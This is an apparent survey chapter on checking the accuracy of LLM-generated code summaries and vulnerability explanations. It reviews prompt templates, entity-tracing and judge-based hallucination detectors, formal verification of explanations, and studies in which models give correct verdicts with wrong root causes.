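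Even the models of late 2026 can make false claims about behaviour in an otherwise good explanation. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 two versions of a program that computes one row of a fractal image, pixel by pixel. Both models correctly judged the versions equivalent in all three of their attempts. But in one explanation, Opus stated that the variables x and y have the same values in both versions whenever the main loop starts a new round. One version resets them at the end of a pixel and the other at the start of the next, so between pixels the two versions can hold different values. In a run that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand, x was 0 in one version and 5 in the other. The next step of Opus's explanation described the timing of the resets correctly. This single example gives no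 error rate, but it resembles the get_min error because the model stated what one would normally expect and did not check it against the code.

### A template with separate fields

A prompt can ask for purpose and behaviour in separate fields, and then for any mismatch between them. Take this invented function from a document-sharing service:

```python
def delete_document(user, doc_id):
    # Only the owner or an admin may delete a document.
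    doc = db.get(doc_id)
    if user.is_admin or user.team_id == doc.team_id:
        db.delete(doc_id)
        return True
    return False
```

Asked what this does, a model might answer that it deletes a document if the user has permission, which leaves out the rule. Or it might answer that it lets the owner or an administrator delete a document, which repeats the comment and is false. A summary in separate fields could look like this:

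| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Let a document's owner or an administrator delete it. Source: comment on line 2. |
| Behaviour | Deletes the document and returns True if the user is an administrator or is on the document's team (line 4). Otherwise returns False. Never checks who owns the document. |
| Assumptions | Earlier code has confirmed who the user is. Users cannot change their own `is_admin` or `team_id`. |
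| Unknowns | Does the calling code check ownership first? Is the comment up to date? |
| Mismatches | Line 4 lets everyone on the team delete the document, although the comment mentions only the owner and administrators. It also refuses an owner who has moved to another team. |

The first mismatch becomes the review finding that any team member can delete a colleague's documents. The reviewer can use the unknowns to decide what to check before reporting it. If the calling code already checks ownership, the finding is a false alarm. If the team has since decided that members may delete each other's documents, the comment needs correcting and the test on line 4 may be fine.

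The closest measured support for such a template comes from CREED, Liu and Böhme's system for finding developers' mistaken assumptions. For the PublicCMS function that cancels payments, CREED inferred the assumption that belonging to the right site is enough to authorise a cancellation, and flagged it as unreasonable. CREED's mistakes also suggest why the template needs a field for unknowns. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each of their 50 functions and judged 13 to be false alarms. In ten of these, CREED had correctly identified how the function could fail, but the function's caller or another function already prevented the problem. CREED also missed a flaw that let users share files they had no permission to download, because the rule against this was specific to that application.

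### Where the purpose comes from

The invented function has a comment that states the rule, but real functions often have no such comment. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libvirt, which manages virtual machines. One function sets how long libvirt waits for a reply from a virtual machine. It never checks whether the caller has read-only access, so a read-only caller could set the waiting time to zero and disrupt the service. Nothing in the function suggests that a check is missing. The evidence is in similar libvirt functions, which reject read-only callers.

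Antaeus looks for the intended rules across the whole project. A model first describes what the software is for, who uses it, what it has to protect and where outsiders can reach it. For each sensitive operation in a function, a model then lists the conditions that would make the operation safe and records whether the code meets them. With Claude Opus 4.7, Antaeus found and correctly explained 20 of 35 known flaws in access control and information exposure. It filtered out concerns that applied equally to many similar operations, which removed about a quarter of the false alarms overall. Many false alarms remained after this filtering, an average of 342 per run in one project.

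If the model has no outside evidence of the code's purpose, it may infer the purpose from the faulty code, which hides the mismatch between purpose and behaviour. Research on software testing, where every test needs an expected result, has documented this problem. In an example from *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model rejected a test because the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code it was supposed to test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites later work in which tests written from faulty code caught only about 14% of faults, down from 25%. The purpose field should therefore include its source, such as a comment, a caller or a similar function, and the model should be free to write "not stated". For get_min, the name is a source, and the mismatch would be between the word "min" and the index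 -1.

A field for assumptions can also show how much of an answer the model has worked out for itself. Wang and colleagues asked models to prove that two programs were equivalent, in a format that software could check, and let them leave a step unproved if they marked it as an assumption. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both produced acceptable proofs for 146 pairs of programs. The verdicts for these pairs were the same, but Sol's assumptions covered 6.6% of the programs' statements, while Luna's covered 76.6% and left most of the argument to the checking software.

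### What different prompts achieve

Much of the research on prompts for code summaries compares general techniques. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the code. A few-shot prompt adds examples of code with good summaries, and retrieval adds related material from a search. A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason step by step, and a critique prompt asks it to find and fix problems in its own answer.

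In 2024, Sun and colleagues compared several of these on 600 functions and found that the elaborate prompts often did no better than a plain zero-shot prompt. GPT-4 scored between 4.42 and 4.55 out of 5 with the zero-shot prompt, depending on the programming language, and between 4.44 and 4.60 with step-by-step questions. Examples lowered its scores slightly. GPT-3.5 did much worse with step-by-step questions than without them, while the small model CodeLlama did best with examples.

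These scores are weak evidence of whether the summaries were true, because GPT-4 graded all of them, including its own, and the criteria included brevity and natural wording as well as accuracy. Each summary was also a single sentence, which leaves little room for the details that a mutation changes. Sample answers can make this worse. One in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) is "Sort a list in ascending order using the bubble sort algorithm." A model that copies this style will give the algorithm's name and leave out how this version works.

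Sun and colleagues also had models write separate summaries of what Java methods do, why they exist and which properties they have, such as conditions that must hold before a call. GPT-4 scored 4.40 for "what", 4.28 for "why" and 4.06 for properties. Models can apparently answer these questions separately, though GPT-4 scored lowest on properties, which are closest to the template's assumptions field.

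More recent studies have found that telling a model to reason step by step has limited value. With this general instruction, o4-mini corrected only 9 of the 81 pairs it had repeatedly got wrong, perhaps because it already reasons before it answers. Asking more specific questions may help more. In a comparison by Liu and Böhme, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 27 of 50 flaws with a step-by-step prompt, 34 with its built-in thinking mode and 39 with CREED's questions. CREED's lead over the thinking mode is only five flaws, so it needs confirming on a larger set.

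Retrieval can supply information that a function's code doesn't contain. Farjana and colleagues cite several studies in which zero-shot summaries lacked detail and missed project-specific terms. For security review, *VulInstruct* draws rules from past vulnerabilities and gives the model the relevant ones as a description of how safe code should behave. This raised recall to 37.7% on a difficult set of known flaws, a reported 50.8% improvement over the best alternative, but still left more than 60% of the flaws undetected.

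Critique prompts have done poorly. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, they lowered CodeLlama's score on Java from 3.42 to 2.15. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested 11 models on converting code from Python 2 to Python 3, where the same line can behave differently. For example, 5 divided by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. When the models reviewed their own conversions, they missed 31.7% of the changes in behaviour they had introduced, with individual models ranging from none to all. Sometimes a model correctly explained the difference between the two versions and then said the behaviour was the same. Review by other agents can instead discard correct findings. When Liu and Böhme had three more agents debate and filter CREED's findings, the number of known flaws it explained fell from 39 to 18, although reviewers had fewer findings to read for each flaw explained.

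The template's mismatch field could fail in the same way, since a model might fill in the purpose and the behaviour correctly and then report no mismatch. A reviewer should compare the two fields even when the model reports no mismatch. Khatib and colleagues used only one prompt, so their results do not show whether separate fields would have exposed the change in get_min. They suggest using mutations to compare prompts. A team could do this with its own code by changing a few functions and checking whether the template reveals more of the changes than a plain request for a summary.

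## Checking a summary claim by claim

A summary usually makes several statements, and a single grade for all of them hides which ones are false. A reviewer can check it in smaller pieces instead:

1. Split the summary into claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.
2. Tie each claim to the part of the code it describes, such as a variable, a call or a condition.
3. Reject any claim about something that isn't in the code.
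4. For the remaining claims, read that part of the code and test whether the description is right.

A claim that passes is grounded, meaning that a reader can trace it to specific code that the model received and that supports the claim.

The invented function `delete_document`, from the document-sharing service, deletes a document if `user.is_admin or user.team_id == doc.team_id`. A model might summarize it as "Fetches the document, confirms that the user is an administrator or the owner, deletes it and records the deletion in the audit log."

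| Claim | Code element | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the document | `db.get`, line 3 | Correct |
| Lets an administrator delete it | `user.is_admin`, line 4 | Correct |
| Confirms that any other user is the owner | `doc.team_id`, line 4 | Wrong: the code compares teams |
| Deletes the document | `db.delete`, line 5 | Correct |
| Records the deletion in the audit log | None | Rejected: the function has no such call |

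Before calling the audit log claim false, a reviewer might look inside `db.delete`.

### Tracing names back to the code

Maharaj and colleagues automated this procedure for Java in their Entity Tracing Framework (ETF). An entity is something with a name in the code, such as a class, method, variable or data type. ETF works in four steps:

1. A parser, which is ordinary software that breaks code into its grammatical parts, lists the entities in the code.
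2. A language model lists the entities in the summary. This step needs a model because words like "list" and "while" can be code or plain English. The model sometimes lists entities that the summary doesn't contain, and a filter removes these.
3. Ordinary text matching compares the two lists. If an entity in the summary has no match in the code, ETF marks the sentences that mention it as unsupported.
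4. For each matched entity, ETF collects every sentence that mentions it. A model reads these sentences alongside the code and labels the description correct, incorrect or irrelevant.

ETF labels the whole summary hallucinated if even one entity is incorrect. Maharaj and colleagues first tried having a model collect the sentences in step 4, but it invented some, reworded others and missed some. Text matching was cheaper and more reliable.

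Matching catches inventions, such as the database in the getJobID summary, but not false statements about things that are in the code. For instance, Llama3-70B summarised a Java method called int16, which adds a column of 16-bit integers to a table. According to the summary, the column has the data type int16, a type that exists in some other languages but not in Java. Because the name int16 is in the code, matching misses the error, and only a model that checks the description can catch it.

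Matching also introduces errors. CodeLlama-7B called the Java class PreparedStatement a "prepared statement", and ETF can miss an entity written this way and leave its description unchecked. Mistral-7B illustrated a short method with a longer version of the same code, and ETF flagged the extra names, although such elaborations can be accurate.

### How often the summaries were wrong

To test ETF, Maharaj and colleagues had seven open models summarise real Java methods, and eight Java experts checked the results. At first, each summary took 30 minutes or more to check, partly because the experts had to search online documentation, so the team kept only about a tenth of the data. At that pace, checking the remaining summaries once would still take one person about 205 hours.

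The resulting dataset, CodeSumEval, has 411 summaries and 9,933 labelled entities. The experts found at least one hallucination in 130 summaries (31.6%) but judged only 303 entities (3.05%) to be wrongly described. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are not estimates for current models.

The two percentages together reveal something about how errors are distributed. The average summary has about 24 entities. If each had an independent 3.05% chance of being wrong, the share of summaries with at least one error would be

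1 − (1 − 0.0305)^24 ≈ 0.52

or about 52%. The actual share was 31.6%, so the errors cluster, with an average of 2.3 in each flawed summary. Some of this comes from the way ETF counts, since one false sentence that mentions three entities can count against all three. Differences in length between summaries would also lower the 52% somewhat. Still, a reviewer who finds one error in a summary has good reason to check the rest of it.

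The experts also assigned a cause to each hallucination. Complex code accounted for 52.1%, and recursion and long conditions were among the common difficulties. These judgements can be close. In one example, a method borrows a database connection from a shared pool and, if an error occurs, returns it marked as broken. CodeLlama-7B wrote that the method does this if the variable `success` is false. Maharaj and colleagues count this as a misread condition because the code doesn't test `success` at that point. But the same error-handling block sets `success` to false, so the summary is nearly right about the effect.

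Missing knowledge was the next most common cause. In one case, a method's first line declares that it may throw an SQLException, a standard Java database error. Granite-20B wrote that the method checks whether its data is null and throws the exception if it is. The method has no such check, so a security reviewer who relied on the summary would wrongly believe that the method guards against null data.

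Misleading names caused 13.2% of the hallucinations, and the remaining cause was misleading comments and other text. One method contained an old, commented-out search pattern that matched pairs such as "name=value". Llama3-70B described that pattern instead of the one in use, which matches single words.

These causes are the experts' interpretations. Errors caused by names were especially hard to separate from errors caused by missing knowledge, since a model that lacks information about a function will base its explanation on the function's name. The earlier renaming experiments are better evidence about the effect of names because they changed only the variable names.

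### How well ETF found the errors

With GPT-4o as the model, ETF scored an F1 of 73% at labelling whole summaries, compared with 28% when GPT-4o simply looked for errors in the summary. These figures average the F1 scores for hallucinated and clean summaries. The comparison makes ETF look better than it should because the baseline is so weak. Calling every summary clean would score 41% on this measure, and GPT-4o's 28% suggests that it flagged almost every summary when asked directly.

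ETF was worse at locating errors. Its F1 for individual entities was 61%, compared with 49% for labelling every entity correct. Its performance also depended on the model. With Mistral-7B, it scored 41% on whole summaries, no better than labelling them all correct. ETF also needs a separate model call for each matched entity, which Maharaj and colleagues warn makes live use difficult.

When checking a summary of code that called a function defined elsewhere, some of the models inferred what the function did from its name and accepted a wrong description. Models make the same mistake when writing summaries. To address this, *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses program analysis to look up the functions, classes and variables that the code refers to. One summary described a function called return_package as returning a package's name as text, but it returns the package itself, which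 is only clear from its definition.

ReFEree splits a summary into sentences, and a model marks each one pass or fail on four criteria: names, data types, functionality and relevance. The final score is the share of passes. With GPT-4.1-mini, checking a summary costs about $0.004. The scores' average correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for Python and 0.48 for Java, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without the looked-up definitions, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.44.

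A security reviewer should look at the results for each sentence, not only the score. In a summary of ten sentences, a false statement about who may delete a document could fail just one of 40 marks and leave the score at 0.975. Bae and colleagues found that the individual marks agreed with human labels about 93% of the time, but they measured this on summaries in which ChatGPT had planted errors, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

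People also read 300 ordinary summaries. Wrong descriptions of what the code does made up 35% of the problems, irrelevant content 33%, and wrong names only 14%, so checking names alone would miss most of these problems. Some of the irrelevant content was true, such as an explanation of the UTC time standard.

### Checking review comments against a change

A review comment discusses a code change and often recommends another. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, trained three small models to write such comments and found hallucinations in 43% to 47% of them. One comment recommended replacing the name orderPathKey, which did not occur in the change. The model with the highest BLEU score, which measures word overlap, also hallucinated the most. Liu and colleagues could not classify 22% to 43% of the comments, depending on the model,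 without facts about the rest of the project.

They then tried to detect hallucinations from statistics such as the model's confidence. Given one hallucinated comment and one sound comment, the best single measure picked out the hallucinated one 56.6% of the time, barely better than chance. A combination of measures reached 69.1%.

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge that reads the comment and the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. The judge looks for evidence in the diff for each claim. Partial support is not enough, and a single unsupported claim makes the whole comment a hallucination. The judge gives a grade from 0, if the diff supports every claim, to 4, if it supports none, and explains its reasons.

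In one case, a comment recommended calling `isPresent()` on a value, which works only if the value has Java's Optional type. The judge's explanation cited a call to `.length()` on the same value in the changed code. Optional has no such method, so the advice could not work, and a developer can verify this in seconds.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested four prompts. One contained only a request for a grade, another added five graded examples, and a third listed steps to follow. The most elaborate, called "tree of thoughts", told the judge to give reasons for and against the comment being grounded, match each claim to lines of the diff, and check whether the comment went beyond the change. The test used 143 comments that Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 had written on code changes at the software company Atlassian. Human annotators found 32 of them (22%) hallucinated.

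| Judge and prompt | F1 | Approximate cost per comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, tree of thoughts | 0.85 | $0.014 |
| Gemini 3, simple prompt | 0.82 | $0.009 |
| GPT-5.1, tree of thoughts | 0.76 | $0.011 |
| GPT-5.1, simple prompt | 0.75 | $0.004 |

The best result means finding about 27 of the 32 hallucinated comments, with about five false alarms. In a sample this small, the gap between 0.82 and 0.85 is only a comment or two, so the simple prompt may be just as good. The examples and the listed steps raised the cost without improving on the simple prompt. Atlassian's review tool writes more than 40,000 comments a month, and checking 40,000 with Gemini 3 and the simple prompt would cost about $360.

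Developers' reactions are less encouraging. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues collected 557 comments that developers had marked with a thumbs up or down, and report that the judge agreed well with these preferences. With Gemini 3 and the simple prompt, 69% of the comments that passed had a thumbs up, compared with 66% of all 557 and, the published figures imply, about 62% of those the judge flagged. Used as a filter, the judge would have removed about a third of the comments that developers liked. A thumbs up can reflect politeness or taste, so this is a weak test of whether comments are true, but the results give little reason to expect that the filter would please developers.

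A security team would face another problem because the judge is given only the diff. In one example, a change replaces a call to getUser with a call to getUserAsync, and the comment warns of SQL injection. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues call this a hallucination because the diff contains no database query. That fairly describes the evidence, but getUserAsync could build an unsafe query in a file outside the diff. With the tree-of-thoughts prompt, the judge can also reject a true comment for raising an unrelated security concern. A security reviewer would want to know about a real flaw even if the change didn't cause it. It would be safer to discard claims that the code contradicts and keep unsupported ones as questions.

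### Turning claims into formal statements

In all these checks, a language model decides whether a description is right. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the final decision to ordinary software. An AI agent searches a codebase to answer a question and explains its answer in prose. A model translates the explanation into statements in Datalog, a logic language, and a program called Soufflé tests whether they support the answer. The test is deterministic, so it always gives the same result on the same input.

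One experiment used bugs in which a program reads a variable before anything has given it a value. The translated explanation had to contain three connected statements:

- uninitialized(x, a): x has no value at line a.
- flow(x, a, y, b): the content of x at line a reaches y at line b.
- use(y, b): the program uses y at line b.

If the chain is complete, Soufflé accepts the explanation. Otherwise the result is "don't know".

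Sistla and colleagues ran an agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash five times on each of 20 bugs. People judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. Soufflé accepted only 18 of these, mostly because the model's translation left out statements that its explanation supported. When the model translated each explanation five times and the results were combined, Soufflé accepted 36, covering 13 of the 20 bugs. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 27 with a single translation. Soufflé accepted none of the 12 invalid explanations. The agent had an easier task than a security reviewer, though, because another tool had already detected each bug in a running program and recorded where it happened.

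In the other experiment, the agent judged whether two versions of some code were equivalent. It answered 8 of 20 questions wrongly, and the check caught 6 of these errors. One error involved a loop that searches a string. The first version tests `str[i] != 0 && i < len`, and the second tests `i < len && str[i] != 0`. The first reads from memory before checking that the position is inside the string, so a bad starting position can make it read beyond the end. The agent called the two versions equivalent, but the formal statements recorded the different order of the tests.

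The check also rejected 3 of the agent's 12 correct answers. In one case, a programmer had rewritten a "switch" statement as an equivalent series of "if" statements, and the vocabulary of formal statements was too coarse to show that the two versions matched. This method takes more effort than using an LLM judge, because it needs several model calls to produce and translate an explanation, and someone must design the vocabulary and the rule for each type of question.

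An explanation is sound if the code supports the claims and the claims support the conclusion. Sistla and colleagues tested only whether the claims support the conclusion, and left checking the claims against the code to future work. An agent could therefore invent consistent claims about a variable and pass. Repeating the translation may add to this risk, because the rule for uninitialized variables only requires that a chain exist. A false statement could complete a chain, and no extra statement can break one. ETF compares descriptions with the code but does not test whether a conclusion follows from them.

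*Viverra* (2026) checks statements directly against generated code instead of translating an explanation. Its guarantees cover runs in which loops repeat no more than a set number of times.

### What a passing summary can leave out

Suppose a tool deletes the two failed claims from the summary of delete_document, leaving "Fetches the document, lets an administrator delete it, and deletes it." Every remaining claim is true, and every name matches the code. But the summary no longer mentions any rule for users who aren't administrators, which is where the flaw lies. The false claim about ownership at least pointed to the flawed line. A tool should therefore replace a failed claim with what the code does, or show the reviewer that the claim failed.

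Neither ETF nor ReFEree measures completeness. Maharaj and colleagues did not have their experts rate it, and Bae and colleagues deliberately left it out. In the earlier mutation tests, some of GPT-4's summaries omitted the changed part of the code.

The clearest figures on omissions come from summaries of bug reports. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 reports from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Each summary had separate sections for the steps that trigger the bug, what happens, and what should happen. About 47.9% of the sections lacked information from the report, while 12.3% contained something invented. The prompt may explain part of the difference, since it prohibited inventing anything but did not require every important detail. The researchers also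 limited the summaries to 90 or 180 tokens, which would have forced some omissions.

They then trained models to detect errors they had planted in summaries. The best model scored an F1 of 0.89 at detecting whether a summary had an error. It correctly identified 95.4% of additions but only 38.3% of removals. The dataset contained nearly equal numbers of removals and additions, so a shortage of examples does not explain the gap. An addition is visible in the summary, but detecting a removal requires knowing what should have been there. The models were small and worked on prose, so the rates may not carry over to code, but the same difficulty applies.

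One partial remedy would be to run the comparison in reverse and list every condition and sensitive call in the code that the summary doesn't mention. ETF's parser already lists what is in the code, and a similar tool could do this. For the shortened summary of delete_document, the list would include `user.team_id == doc.team_id`, which the reviewer needs to see. This would not help with a missing permission check, as in the libvirt function, because there is no line to include.

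## When the verdict is right and the explanation is wrong

A security explanation can point to the wrong line even when the verdict is correct. Lu and colleagues give an example from a C function called get_conn_text. For one kind of network address, the function copies text with a call to strncpy that can read past the end of the memory holding the text. A later line builds a string with sprintf, which doesn't check whether its output will fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable but named sprintf as the cause. It described the strncpy call as a partial protection and "good practice".

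A developer who followed this explanation would probably replace sprintf with a version that limits the length and consider the problem fixed. The faulty strncpy call would still be there, and the next person to read the report would have a reason not to check that call.

Sonnet 4.5 may have judged both calls by their reputation. Programmers often recommend strncpy over the older strcpy because it takes a maximum length. But they usually set that maximum to the size of the destination. If the source is shorter than the maximum and lacks the zero byte that ends a C string, strncpy reads past the end of the source.

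Checking this explanation claim by claim might not expose the error, because both calls are in the code and sprintf does write without checking the length. The error is in how the explanation connects these facts to the verdict.

### How often the root cause was wrong

To measure how common such errors are, Lu and colleagues needed a reliable account of each flaw's root cause. Public CVE descriptions are often too brief, so they had GPT-5 write a diagnosis from the description, the code that fixed the flaw and the developers' discussions. For 100 randomly chosen flaws, two of the researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's answer, and their conclusions matched it every time. The team added 14 flaws with conflicting evidence that human reviewers had resolved. The test used the vulnerable and patched versions of the code for each of these 114 flaws.

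Ten models judged all 228 versions, each with two prompts. The models ranged from small ones, such as Llama 3.2 3B, to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The basic prompt supplied the code and its surrounding context. The other prompt also named a type of weakness and asked whether the code contained it. The models gave 4,560 answers in all, and each answer had to include a verdict and a root cause.

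GPT-5 then compared each root cause with the reference. It accepted differences in wording but rejected an explanation that attributed the flaw to a different variable, function or check, left out an essential step, or was too generic to tie to the code. To test this judge, the researchers read 400 of the answers. They found that 9% of GPT-5's rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances were wrong.

| Prompt | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with a wrong root cause |
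|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,172 | 406 (34.6%) |
| Naming the type of weakness | 1,222 | 319 (26.1%) |
| Both | 2,394 | 725 (30.3%) |

The judge was slightly too strict. If its error rates were the same for correct verdicts as for the whole sample, the true share would be about 29%.

The 2,394 correct verdicts are only 52.5% of the answers. Half the versions were vulnerable, so guessing would have produced about as many. Many of the correct verdicts were therefore probably luck, which would help explain why the reasons given for them were often wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions with the basic prompt but found the right cause for fewer than 10%. Stronger models also gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts. Of Grok-4's 128 correct verdicts with the basic prompt, 39 (30.5%) had the wrong cause.

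Grok-4's total of 128 is more than the number of vulnerable functions, so these totals include correct "safe" verdicts. A wrong explanation of why code is safe can also do harm. If it names the wrong check, a developer may later remove the one that keeps the code safe.

Naming the type of weakness helped with some flaws much more than others. Across all answers, it cut the error rate for null-pointer flaws from 72.5% to 52.0%. The rate fell only from 63.7% to 57.7% for out-of-bounds reads, the type in the strncpy case, and stayed at 55.8% for integer overflows. A reviewer who starts from a scanner alert usually has a type to give the model, but the alert can be wrong about it. Lu and colleagues always supplied the right type, so their results don't show what a model would do with a wrong one.

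They also calculated a "reasoning F1", which counts a flaw as missed if the model flags the function but gives the wrong cause. For Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the ordinary F1 was around 60–65%, but the reasoning F1 was between about 29% and 50%, depending on the model and the prompt.

A stricter test paired each flaw with its patch. To pass, a model had to explain the flaw in the vulnerable version and also reason correctly about the patched one. Every model passed on fewer than 30% of the pairs. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model that identifies a flaw fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. That seems too strong, because the failed pairs also include flaws the model never identified.

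### Rewriting the code without changing the flaw

An explanation may be correct because the model followed the code, or because the code looked like a familiar example of the flaw. To distinguish these cases, Lu and colleagues rewrote code without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs.

The researchers used 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of short programs written to contain known weaknesses, because real projects would have been hard to rewrite automatically without altering the flaw. They removed comments and names that gave away the answer and left the lines that cause the flaw unchanged. They then compiled every rewritten program, and two researchers checked that its meaning was the same.

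The table gives the reasoning F1 for the original programs, then for the rewritten ones.

| Model | Basic prompt | Prompt naming the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 → 72.1 | 88.7 → 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 → 57.8 | 86.7 → 71.1 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 → 23.6 | 92.8 → 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 → 22.9 | 96.0 → 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 → 11.9 | 67.3 → 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 → 24.1 | 51.5 → 57.8 |
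| Average of all ten models | 53.5 → 26.8 | 62.0 → 47.5 |

With the basic prompt, the average score halved. The only score in the test that rose was Claude Sonnet 4's when the weakness was named. Its answers explicitly identified the code as transformed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22.9 on the rewritten programs with the basic prompt and 80.0 when the prompt named the weakness. With that hint, it could evidently trace most of these flaws through the added code. Without it, the model may have blamed other code that looked suspicious, and the rewriting had added more code of that kind.

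Memorization may explain some of the drop. Juliet has been public for years, so models may have been trained on the original programs and their answers. GPT-4o similarly recalled old outputs in the renaming experiments by Le and colleagues. Whatever the cause, a model that explains a textbook flaw well may not explain the same flaw in unfamiliar code.

### What went wrong in the explanations

From their reading of the 400 answers, Lu and colleagues drew up a list of twelve failure modes in four groups.

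| Group | Failure mode | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Wrong focus | Examines code that has nothing to do with the flaw |
| Reading the code | Data flow | Loses track of a value as it passes through variables and calls |
| | Control flow | Misjudges which branches and loops can run, and when |
| | Logic inside a function | Misunderstands a local operation or calculation |
| | Logic between functions | Misunderstands a call, or how the code interacts with files, threads or memory |
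| Reasoning | Incomplete evidence | Ignores something that refutes its conclusion, such as an existing check |
| | Spurious cause | Blames a superficial feature of the code |
| | False premise | Assumes something wrong about the inputs or a library function |
| | Contradiction | Makes statements that cannot all be true |
| Generated text | Hallucination | Describes variables, calls or dependencies that don't exist |
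| | Over-inference | Builds a far-fetched attack from a weak clue |
| | Redundancy | Repeats generic statements that don't bear on the argument |

The explanation of get_conn_text seems to combine two of these, a spurious cause (sprintf) and a false premise about how strncpy behaves.

GPT-5 then sorted all 2,846 answers with a wrong root cause, including those whose verdict was also wrong. Its labels agreed only moderately well with the researchers' labels, so the counts are rough. But for all ten models, misread code and faulty reasoning were the most common problems, and invented facts were rarer. For example, DeepSeek-V3 ignored contrary evidence in 109 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 misunderstood the logic inside a function in 66, and Grok-4 hallucinated code in 21.

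A tool that rejects any answer naming a variable or call missing from the code would catch those 21 answers but pass most of the others, which are wrong about code that does exist. Bae and colleagues found much the same in ordinary code summaries.

The failures also tended to occur together. A model might misjudge when a branch runs, use that as a premise and then blame the wrong operation. Someone reading only the conclusion would see a single error and could miss where it began. (Lu and colleagues' training method, DAGVUL, makes a model state which earlier steps each new step depends on.)

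Invention may have been rare partly because Lu and colleagues supplied the code surrounding each function, which left the models less to guess. Many review tools send much less code.

### A hand audit of use-after-free explanations

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* used less code and newer models. The models explained 64 use-after-free flaws and their repairs in free-form prose. Two experts checked each verdict, the type of flaw the model named, any outside facts it cited, and whether the code supported its claims.

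| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 4 26B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 60% | 59% | 46% | 59% |
| Vulnerable functions with the right type named | 16% | 13% | 3% | 13% |
| Repaired functions flagged as vulnerable | 49% | 38% | 74% | 46% |
| Pairs with both versions flagged | 44% | 33% | 58% | 42% |
| Responses with unverifiable claims | 19% | 28% | 22% | 34% |

The verdicts were again close to chance. The figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions but named use-after-free for only 16%, so most of its correct warnings were about other kinds of flaw. A few of these may have been real, since patching one flaw doesn't remove others. But a developer relying on the warnings would usually have been looking for the wrong flaw.

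Flagging both the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function is a sign of the same problem. When GPT-5.5 flagged a vulnerable function, it also flagged the repaired one about 64% of the time. If its reasons for the warning still applied after the repair, they are very unlikely to have depended on the flaw.

The last row counts claims that the experts could not check against the supplied code, such as the one about disk_seqf_stop. Separately, Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as known CVEs and their fixes, in 44% of its responses, and the experts found 61% of these claims wrong. The other models cited such knowledge in at most 2% of responses.

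In one case, Sonnet 5 flagged both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a Linux function, kvm_ioctl_create_device, and cited CVE-2019-6974. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* treats the citation as false because that CVE is a reference-counting defect, not a use-after-free. Reference counting tracks how many parts of a program still use an object, so that the program can free it once none do. But the public entry for CVE-2019-6974 describes a reference-counting mistake in the same function that leads to a use-after-free. The citation therefore seems right for the vulnerable version and wrong only for the repaired one, so the 61% may include some debatable cases.

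The paper's abstract states that approximately 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, which goes further than this table. The table covers all responses and does not separate those with correct verdicts. For three of the models, it shows unverifiable claims in fewer than 30% of responses and almost no outside knowledge. Sonnet 5 could reach about 60% only if hardly any of its responses had both an unverifiable claim and a false citation. The table's range of 19–34% for unverifiable claims is safer to quote.

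That range and the 30.3% from Lu and colleagues measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the two studies agree. The 30.3% is the share of correct verdicts whose explanations give the wrong root cause. The 19–34% is the share of all responses that make claims beyond the supplied code, whether or not the root cause is right. The explanation of get_conn_text gives the wrong cause but makes no claim about unseen code, while another explanation could give the right cause and add an unsupported remark about the calling function. The studies also used different models, types of flaw and amounts of context, and most of the grading in one was automated.

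### Earlier tests on small programs

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) built SecLLMHolmes, a test with 228 pieces of code, and graded the reasons that eight models gave as well as their verdicts. For comparison, security experts had written a 100-word explanation of each piece of code.

One of the programs replaces special characters in text. It rejects any text of 32 characters or more and reserves a buffer with room for each character to grow to four. But an ampersand becomes the five characters `&amp;`, so a text of ampersands can overflow the buffer. A Google model, codechat-bison, correctly called the program vulnerable but said the program did not check the length of its input. The program does check the length, so a developer who took this advice would add a second check and leave the overflow in place.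 When the researchers repeated the same prompt, the model at one point called the program safe.

GPT-4 made a mistake on this program similar to the one in the strncpy case. When Ullah and colleagues added a safe call to strcat, which joins two strings without a length limit, GPT-4 called the program vulnerable and blamed strcat. With strncat, which takes a limit, it called the program safe, although the flaw with the ampersand was there both times.

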